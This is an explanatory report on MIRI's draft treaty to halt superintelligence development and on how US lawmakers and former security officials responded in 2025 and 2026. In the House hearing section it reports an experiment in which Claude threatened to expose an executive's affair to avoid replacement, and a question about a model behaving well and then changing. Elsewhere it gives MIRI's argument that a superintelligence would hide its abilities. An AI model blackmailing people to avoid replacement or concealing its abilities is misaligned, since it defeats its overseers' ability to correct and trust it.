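# How legislators and security officials responded to MIRI's call for a treaty against superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

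## What MIRI asks governments to agree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to agree internationally to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly all strategically important tasks. During 2025 and 2026, politicians and officials in the United States, Britain, Canada and the United Nations considered what to do about ASI, some of them after meeting MIRI's staff. Several campaign groups were also pressing them for similar things, some AI companies had begun to talk about slowing down, and a series of incidents with AI systems in 2026 alarmed people who had never heard of MIRI. Distinguishing MIRI's influence from these others requires knowing exactly what it asks for.

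### From technical research to politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its original aim was nearly the opposite: to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, this aim rested on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong. From about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to act in keeping with human values, and for most of the next two decades it spoke mainly to researchers. The results disappointed its leaders, one of whom, Nate Soares, wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

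MIRI turned to politics in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who had just become chief executive, wrote in the January 2024 update that it did so because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings of extinction than it expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

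Bourgon now ranked policy and communications above research. His policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not go that far, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later. He thought the plan "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She believed MIRI had most to offer in research, and she did not count on substantial regulation within one to three years.

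In 2024 MIRI expanded its communications team and launched a programme on technical AI governance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two members of the new Technical Governance Team, surveyed how governments might respond to advanced AI, and the team favoured an off switch leading to a halt. MIRI published a first treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in September 2025 alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty text warned that its writers were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Two months later the team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), hereafter the MIRI draft.

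### Why a treaty

MIRI wants a treaty because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour by hand. The training automatically adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or set them directly. Scher and colleagues argue that such a system, once capable enough to overpower humanity, might kill everyone deliberately, to stop people from building rivals to it, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal unrelated to human survival. The danger would be the same whichever country built it, so one country stopping alone would not be enough. They estimate that a halt in the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without enforcement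 elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. They also oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Although MIRI is nearly certain that superintelligence would cause extinction, they argue that even a 10% chance, a figure they attribute to many experts, would justify a halt.

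### The ban and the limits on training

Under the ban in Article I, each party undertakes not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in states outside the agreement. Article II defines superintelligence more drastically than usual, as an AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues would treat anyone who exceeds the agreement's training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

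The training limits are set in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the number of them in a training run is a rough measure of the run's size. The figure 10²² is a one followed by 22 zeros.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques from an approved list |
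| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Companies had trained models above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP well before it appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one of the same size. MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits training computation instead, and sets the limit low to leave a margin. It could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

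### Chips and research

Governments would enforce the limit on computation by monitoring AI chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to locate every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors and bring it into a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chips could remain privately owned.

The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A permitted, unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in a little over seven days, but would need an impractical two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited threshold in under three hours. Centres of that size are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence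 services could probably find centres a tenth as large. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Scher guessed that about three factories produce the key component.

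Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from inference, the everyday running of a finished model, which the agreement allows. They could use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun samples of the work an operator had declared. They could also restrict the data links between groups of chips, since large training runs need constant communication between chips and inference needs much less. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher described the research behind them as early-stage. The permission for inference also rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could do little to help build a superintelligence. The authors warned that checks would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved.

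Limits on computation would become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold, the gap between the prohibition and monitoring thresholds, in a little over four years. In December 2025, MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match abilities already reached elsewhere might fall 60-fold a year. A hundredfold fall would then take about thirteen months.

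Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across separate sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. It would also bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing such research if the treaty body classed it as prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher conceded that verifying a research ban "looks pretty hard" and counted it among the plan's weak points.

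### Who decides, and what happens to states that refuse

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, initially with two members, the United States and China, acting by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, maintain the list of approved training techniques and adjust the numerical limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately for up to thirty days. The September 2025 text had proposed a structure more like a United Nations agency, with a fifteen-seat council that would settle most questions by majority vote. The November text instead gave control, and much of the work of checking compliance, to the United States and China.

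A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own facilities, and the other government would have to rely on its own intelligence services. The council's members can also amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties.

Article XII covers anyone who tries to build superintelligence, whether inside or outside the agreement. Parties first apply pressure through trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If that fails, or if there is no time for it, a party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The state that acts needs credible evidence, must keep the action necessary and proportionate, and must publicly declare what it is targeting and when it will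 stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime. Other parties agree in advance not to treat such an action as aggression. The council reviews each action, but the article does not require its consent beforehand. The precedents Scher and colleagues list include Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

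A state may withdraw with twelve months' notice. Before it leaves, it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains subject to Article XII afterwards.

### No political will yet

The paper's abstract says there "does not yet exist the political will" for such an agreement, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept the sentence when the paper appeared under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, inspectors might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its new surveillance powers. They consider a race to superintelligence worse.

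In an appendix they sketch a gradual route that begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and then negotiated limits. They call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In a note to the September 2025 text, MIRI had advised against smaller first steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, because it considered the situation "already clearly out-of-hand". In its *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, MIRI answers the objection about political will by arguing that many policies lack support until a crisis, a popular movement or a better understanding among policymakers changes things quickly. This is a fair account of how past policies gained support, but it gives no particular reason to expect the change in this case.

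### The four parts of the demand

Fifteen articles are too many to hold up against every speech and bill. Four parts carry most of the weight:

- a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence (Article I)
- a present halt to large training runs, with the research restrictions that keep it from eroding (Articles IV and VIII)
- international verification, through chip tracking, inspections and checks on chip use (mainly Articles V to VII, IX and X)
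- enforcement against states that stay out, from denying them chips to the measures in Article XII

A proposal can contain one of these four elements without the others. For example, a country could pass a law under which anyone who builds or releases a superintelligent AI goes to prison. That law would ban superintelligence, but the country's companies could still train models of any size, provided no court found one of them superintelligent. No foreign inspectors would enter their data centres, and competitors in other countries could carry on as before.

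The words "halt", "ban" and "pause" cause similar confusion. MIRI demands a halt, meaning an international stop to frontier AI development for as long as necessary. When it announced the draft in November 2025, MIRI said the draft "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities", possibly for decades. A ban legally prohibits building or deploying superintelligence, and may leave all other AI development unrestricted. Tens of thousands of people signed a call for such a ban in late 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed a bill that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), would bar "super-intelligent" models.

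A pause is a stop that lasts until a stated condition is met. The line between a pause and a halt is not sharp, because the MIRI draft sets conditions for its own end, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and Scher introduced the treaty as one "to pause AI development". The halt differs from a pause in that it starts now and governments must plan for it to last decades. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, asked for much less in June 2026, writing that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quoted the statement with approval and urged readers to ask their representatives for an international halt, which Anthropic had not endorsed. Others want only a slower pace. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026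 to delay superintelligence until 2040 because it believes people cannot prevent it altogether.

### Two scales for the response

Political responses differ in weight, and the evidence that MIRI had anything to do with them differs in strength, so each needs its own scale.

This report uses a four-step scale for how far an idea got. The first step is a remark, in which a politician or official speaks or writes about the idea in an interview, speech or post without committing anyone to it. The second is testimony, which puts the idea on the record of a legislative committee. The third is a bill, a text that a legislator introduces and others can amend or vote on, though more often they ignore it. The fourth is a government position, in which those who speak for a government state what it will support or refuse. Only governments can conclude a treaty, so for MIRI's purposes the step from a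 bill to a government position is the largest.

This report uses three grades for evidence of a link to MIRI. "MIRI named or consulted" means that a politician, a document or a credible report mentions MIRI, its staff, the book or the draft as a source, or records a meeting. "Shared aim only" means that somebody asks for at least one of the four parts, but there is no sign that they got it from MIRI. "No known link" covers measures with other origins and aims, such as an incident-reporting rule that a legislator drafts after an incident.

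The public record can overstate or understate MIRI's influence. A senator who cites the book may have held the same opinion before reading it, and private briefings of legislators, aides or officials leave no public trace unless someone reports them. Bourgon also noted in the January 2024 update that MIRI's charitable status limits what it can do to get policies enacted, and that it works closely with organisations that are freer to campaign. Some of MIRI's influence may therefore have reached legislators under another group's name.

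## First approaches to officials and the June 2025 House hearing

MIRI began preparing material for policymakers well before the book appeared. In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, published its communications strategy, which named policymakers and their staff as the main audience. Because some policymakers and staff lacked the background to judge MIRI's claims, Duleba also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, "particularly those with experience in national security". She did not expect MIRI to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, and did not think it needed to.

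Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She declined because she thought ordinary political bargaining would reduce any serious law to an ineffective compromise. She wrote that many other organisations already softened their staff's private views in public. MIRI would state its full demand and accept that some people might stop inviting it. She planned to use op-eds, podcasts, interviews, books and a new website, but did not explain how these would reach security advisers in particular.

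### The September 2024 briefing paper

That September, MIRI (2024) summarized its case in a short paper, *MIRI Briefing on Extinction Risk from AI*. MIRI did not rule out superintelligence arriving within a year or two, and said it would be surprised if superintelligence were still several decades away. It argued that waiting for proof of danger would probably be fatal, because a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could win.

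In the paper, MIRI asked for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what is needed to build it, for as long as necessary. It argued that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, because superintelligence was "a global suicide bomb". It also asked for the off switch that Bourgon had already proposed. MIRI wanted governments to promptly begin tracking the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites, write plans for a shutdown, and decide who would order it. It hoped the off switch would attract wider support than a ban, because the same arrangements could help contain smaller AI accidents.

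The main text contained the ban and the beginnings of verification. It set no limit on the size of training runs and had no provision for countries that refused to take part. MIRI added both in the treaty texts a year later.

### Replies to government consultations

MIRI's governance team also made more modest proposals in response to government requests for comment. Two responses, listed on MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page, concerned guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and its AI Safety Institute. MIRI asked NIST to add the risks of misaligned AI to its profile of generative AI. It also asked the institute to stress how uncertain tests of AI abilities are and to use less optimistic language.

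A third reply, in October 2024, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau had proposed that companies report every quarter on their most advanced models and largest computing clusters. MIRI (2024) supported the rule and asked for more:

- prompt notice, for example within one business week, if a company unexpectedly decided to train a model above the reporting threshold
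- the location of each cluster, the number and type of its chips, and the share of its work that was training rather than inference
- the steps for shutting a cluster down completely, and the names of those authorised to order it
- details of how companies were using AI to speed up their own AI research.

To show why shutdown plans mattered, MIRI cited a fire at a French data centre where it took three hours to cut the electricity. MIRI also offered officials technical briefings.

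These requests match the off switch in the September paper almost item by item, but the word "extinction" does not appear in the reply. An official could have accepted every request without sharing MIRI's view of superintelligence. The proposed rule was based on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

The new administration then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. According to its summary, MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* described AI as an existential risk. It also discussed maintaining US technological leadership, coordinating with China and restricting the spread of dangerous AI, and presented its recommendations as useful regardless of the reader's views on extinction. Duleba had promised the "full unvarnished message", but in formal consultations MIRI was willing to argue for partial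 measures by appealing to other people's priorities.

MIRI disclosed little about its private contacts. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe wrote that staff had adjusted their priorities after conversations with unnamed "DC policy insiders" and that some of the work required discretion. In a December 2024 reply to the forum user Roko, another member of the communications team mentioned "some work in DC". A reader of MIRI's (2024) end-of-year update complained that it barely described anything MIRI had done that year. A staff member conceded this and said much of the year's energy had gone into hiring and setting up teams. MIRI's contact with officials before 2025 was probably limited.

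### Mark Beall's two races

On 25 June 2025 a former Pentagon official told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in writing that the United States might need a treaty on superintelligence. The committee, which examines American competition with China, had called the hearing to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI, according to its notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened by declaring "a new Cold War", according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

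The official was Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Defense Department's Joint AI Center and co-founded Gladstone AI, a company concerned with the security of the most advanced models. By 2025 he was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that favours some safety rules for powerful AI. The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

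In his written statement, Beall (2025) divided the competition with China into two races. The first was a familiar contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he wanted America to win through "deregulation and acceleration" and by getting AI to its armed forces faster. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". If any nation developed superintelligence under present conditions, he wrote, the world could face an existential crisis. He argued that this race "cannot be won – only survived" and compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis.

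He concluded from this that "we may need a treaty that channels competition away from mutual destruction". He thought America should keep out-competing China commercially and militarily, but be open to a narrow dialogue between the two governments on superintelligence. If they could find adequate means of verification, "then maybe there could be a deal".

Beall's spoken statement was milder than his written one. He dropped the words "treaty" and "survived", and shortened "existential crisis" to "crisis". He also added a condition: the United States should consider talks with China if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. He said the talks might cover "superintelligence guardrails" and assured members that he was not proposing to send Beijing "Facebook friend requests". The spoken statement was longer than the written one, so lack of time does not explain the changes.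 Beall may have judged that this committee would not welcome the word "treaty".

### How his treaty differs from MIRI's

Beall testified five months before the MIRI draft appeared, so he could not have been responding to it. Set against the four parts of MIRI's demand, his proposal covers the following:

| Part | MIRI draft | Beall's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence | A possible treaty on superintelligence, with its terms left open |
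| Present halt | Limits on training runs and research | None; faster American development, with talks if uncontrollable systems seem imminent |
| Verification | Chip tracking, inspections and checks on chip use | A condition of any deal, with no methods given |
| Enforcement against states that stay out | Measures from trade restrictions to military strikes | None in the treaty; US export controls on China |

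Verification is the clearest common ground. Beall also supported the Chip Security Act, Moolenaar's bill to require location checks on advanced AI chips. The bill was meant to stop chip smuggling to China, but an international agreement would need similar technology to locate chips.

Beall and MIRI disagree mainly over whether governments can restrain the race to superintelligence while pressing ahead with commercial and military AI. Beall assumed that they could. MIRI thinks the same chips and the same general-purpose training lead to both. When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked where the red line was, Beall said it was AI that could build its own successors. By MIRI's reasoning, a developer might not learn that a model had crossed that line until after building it. Beall proposed that the government test models and train its own experts, which might give warning but would not by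 itself stop anyone from building such a model.

One advantage of Beall's position is that rivals have accepted similar limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while competing in almost everything else. Governments that would never give up the commercial race might still agree to restrain its most dangerous part, if they could identify it in time.

### What the members said

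Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip, which he introduced as *The Matrix*, and described "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He used it to warn about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He feared both that AGI would escape control and that China would dominate it, but he said that neither American nor Chinese AI "should be released until we know it is safe".

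Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an Anthropic experiment. The company had given its model Claude access to a fictional firm's emails, which implied that the firm would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark told Dunn not to worry, because companies research such behaviour and publish the results. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that it could, and that one of his teams would need about a month to test one model for this. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

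Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to MIRI's reasoning. She told Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Beall had not used the word "existential" aloud, so she or her staff had probably read the written version. She asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She was treating an American superintelligence as a possible danger in itself, which most of her colleagues did not do. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

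Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an international agreement, comparing it to the Geneva Conventions. His main concern was autonomous weapons, and he wanted the agreement chiefly to restrain America's adversaries, since he trusted American companies to follow norms on their own. Mahnken said the world was "so far from that at this point". Beall listed superintelligence as one of three subjects on which Washington needed to know what it wanted, but Moulton's time ended before Beall could explain. No member asked about the treaty in Beall's written statement.

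Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, instead wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because he expected the first country to build superintelligence to become the century's superpower. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked whether too much attention to safety would make America lose the race. Fox Business's *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on the same question.

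The hearing encouraged observers who worry about advanced AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported an awareness among lawmakers that "would have been unthinkable just months ago", although it noted that Congress also seemed poised to block state AI laws for a decade. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the analyst Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz himself found that most of the hearing was rhetoric about beating China. The transcript supports this, as only two of the fourteen members who spoke, Tokuda and Torres, mentioned superintelligence, and Torres wanted America to build it first.

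### The AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi also announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. Mowshowitz objected that nobody knows how to ensure either. If he is right, a strict version of the bill would have kept AGI off the market until researchers solved the problem. But Krishnamoorthi spoke of holding back release, so companies might still have been free to train such systems and use them internally. In its briefing paper, MIRI says the danger begins before release, during development.

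A supporter soon urged readers to help draft the AGI Safety Act, in a post titled *YOU get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress!*. Krishnamoorthi does not appear to have introduced the bill. It therefore remained a remark on the four-step scale, and Beall's suggestion of a treaty counts as testimony. On the day of the hearing, Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar did introduce a different bill, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. By April 2026, Ro Khanna had taken over as the committee's senior Democrat (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026).

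### No documented link to MIRI

Neither the transcript nor Beall's written statement mentions MIRI, its staff or its publications. Beall told Moran that AI systems are "grown" rather than built, a word MIRI's briefing paper also uses, but the comparison was already common among AI researchers. He could have read the briefing paper or Barnett and Scher's research agenda, published seven weeks before the hearing, but nothing in his testimony indicates that he had.

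The members drew their examples from sources other than MIRI. Dunn and Krishnamoorthi relied on Anthropic's experiments, and Krishnamoorthi also cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Beall's testimony fits the grade "shared aim only" because he wanted verified limits on superintelligence. The AGI Safety Act has no known link to MIRI.

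## What former security officials said about the book and the treaty

Beall's testimony shows no sign of MIRI's influence, but other former officials soon commented directly on MIRI's work. Before Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in September 2025, MIRI circulated advance copies, and six people who had worked in American national security wrote endorsements. In a year-end appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) cited "strong blurbs from the national security establishment", including some from a retired three-star general and several former directors of the White House National Security Council (NSC). NSC directors are staff members, not heads of the council. The general, Jack Shanahan, doubts that AI will cause human extinction.

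### What the endorsers accepted

Book endorsements are weak evidence of what people believe. People who dislike a book usually decline to endorse it, and those who agree to write an endorsement tend to be generous. The six also wrote their endorsements before MIRI published its November draft, so they were not commenting on its training limits or its provisions for military strikes. The book does propose a treaty, under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

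| Endorser | Former post | On the extinction argument | On what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | NSC senior director for arms control and nonproliferation | Finds it compelling | Governments should act collectively |
| Fiona Hill | NSC senior director | Calls the analysis "chilling" and the book serious | Praises the authors' plea to step back |
| R.P. Eddy | NSC director | Treats the book as a warning | "Demand the guardrails" |
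| Emma Sky | Political adviser to the commander of US forces in Iraq | Summarises it and calls the authors credible | Caution |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Readers need not agree with it | Readers need not agree with the proposals |
| Jack Shanahan | First director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Sceptical | The proposals deserve serious consideration |

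Of the former officials, Wolfsthal endorsed the book most strongly. He worked on nuclear policy in Barack Obama's White House and now directs work on global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries two versions of his endorsement. In the long one, he writes that the benefits people imagine from AGI would count for nothing if it wiped out humanity, and that the book makes "a compelling case" that it almost certainly would. He adds that companies' incentives to build superintelligence will prevail unless governments recognise the risks and act together. In the short version, the "if" is gone, "AGI" has become "superhuman AI", and governments "must" act. The editing makes him sound more emphatic but doesn't misstate his view of the argument. Neither version mentions a treaty.

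The cuts to Spaulding's endorsement matter more. She ran what is now the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's main agency for protecting computer networks and infrastructure. The short version keeps only her remark that the authors raise "an incredibly serious issue" that demands attention. In the full version, she recommends the book without endorsing its conclusions, telling readers that they "don't have to agree with the prediction or prescriptions" to find it thought-provoking.

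Hill also did not fully adopt the argument as her own. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, quotes her description of the authors' analysis, in which a super-empowered AI would have "no need for humanity and ample capacity to eliminate us". Her praise for their "eloquent and urgent plea" suggests sympathy with that view, but she does not say that she expects extinction or what she wants governments to do. Sky's endorsement is similar. Eddy calls for action but gives no details, and "guardrails" could mean almost any rule for AI companies.

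Shanahan is the most informative of the six because he endorsed the book despite disagreeing with it. He ran the military centre that Beall had helped to launch, and MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reported that people in Washington were surprised he had endorsed the book. He wrote that he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction, but that this might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". He thought governments should guard against worst-case outcomes anyway, and he called the book's proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" important. A treaty is the largest of those proposals, so he was probably willing to have officials examine one, though he did not say he would sign it.

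Serving officials were more guarded. According to MIRI, many of the members of Congress, executive-branch officials and staff who had recently discussed the book declined to comment publicly, often after praising it in private. MIRI is the only source for the private praise, which may have been politeness toward an author's colleagues.

### Does the treaty depend on the prediction?

Shanahan's position raises the question of whether someone who rejects MIRI's forecast has any reason to want its treaty. Jakub Kraus, a journalist who had worked at an AI policy group, examined the forecast in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), published in Lawfare, which covers national-security law. He argued that the book had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen before anyone built one.

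Kraus thought near-future AI systems might be clever enough to help solve alignment and still safe enough to use. On the second question, he pointed out that intelligence is not the same as power. A hostile system would have to get past tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories, and other AI models could monitor it for signs of malice. His third criticism concerned the book's fictional AI, Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a world with no meaningful AI regulation and little safety testing. Kraus thought a society with such powerful AI would be far more alert. Legislators began to consider bills on superintelligence in 2026, so he was at least partly right, though this alertness may not lead to adequate rules.

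Kraus concluded that less drastic measures than the treaty could also be valuable, particularly if superintelligence turned out to be fairly easy to align, but he granted that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Scher and colleagues base much of their case on this point, arguing that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%. They add that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war, so it might win support from people who do not fear misalignment. This is a better argument for sceptics like Shanahan than the book's near-certainty, but they would still have to decide whether the treaty would work and what new dangers it would create.

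### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book appeared, several prominent security figures signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, later counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

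The most senior military signatory was Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* reported that Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also quotes Wolfsthal and Beall as signatories. It omits "former" from Wolfsthal's White House title, though he served under Obama.

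Wolfsthal wrote that a technology as lethal as humanity "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know it cannot escape human control. Beall warned that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". He had told Congress in June that America should accelerate its commercial and military AI, which is consistent with the Statement because it does not restrict other AI development. The announcement does not quote Mullen or Rice, so their signatures show only that they support the Statement's thirty words.

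Of the four parts of MIRI's demand, the Statement contains only the ban:

| | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research |
| When limits apply to current work | Not stated | As soon as the agreement takes effect |
| Who checks | Not stated | A technical body, inspectors and intelligence services |
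| What happens to states that refuse | Not stated | Sanctions and, as a last resort, strikes |
| When it ends | Scientific consensus and public support | Possible conditions include a long record of success in alignment, expert consensus and controls on misuse |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, called it a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Mowshowitz also signed, and in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he read it narrowly, as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He observed that its loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI companies during that time, whereas the MIRI draft would immediately stop them from training large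 new models.

Soares signed the Statement, although according to Mowshowitz he would have written a different one. MIRI's governance team then used it to introduce their November draft, which they presented as showing what such a prohibition could look like in practice. But the Statement came from the Future of Life Institute, and nothing connects Mullen's or Rice's signature to MIRI. On this report's scale of evidence, Mullen and Rice only share an aim with MIRI. Wolfsthal had separately praised MIRI's book.

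### Objections to the Statement

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI until August 2025, called the Statement counterproductive. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that any real policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global body with almost unchecked power. He also could not see how existing AI research would continue if developers had to prove safety first.

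Scott Alexander, a writer on AI, replied that people can establish that they share a goal before they agree on a plan. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to carry out. The MIRI draft, published the following month, partly supports Ball. It supplies the missing details, which include bans on research and a council on which two governments hold the decisive power.

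Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but reply that an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology, which they consider a greater danger to freedom. They suggest multilateral controls, narrowly written powers and transparency as safeguards. The comparison assumes that somebody could build and control a superintelligence. MIRI thinks present methods would not allow this, so the argument is an answer to people who are more hopeful about alignment than MIRI is.

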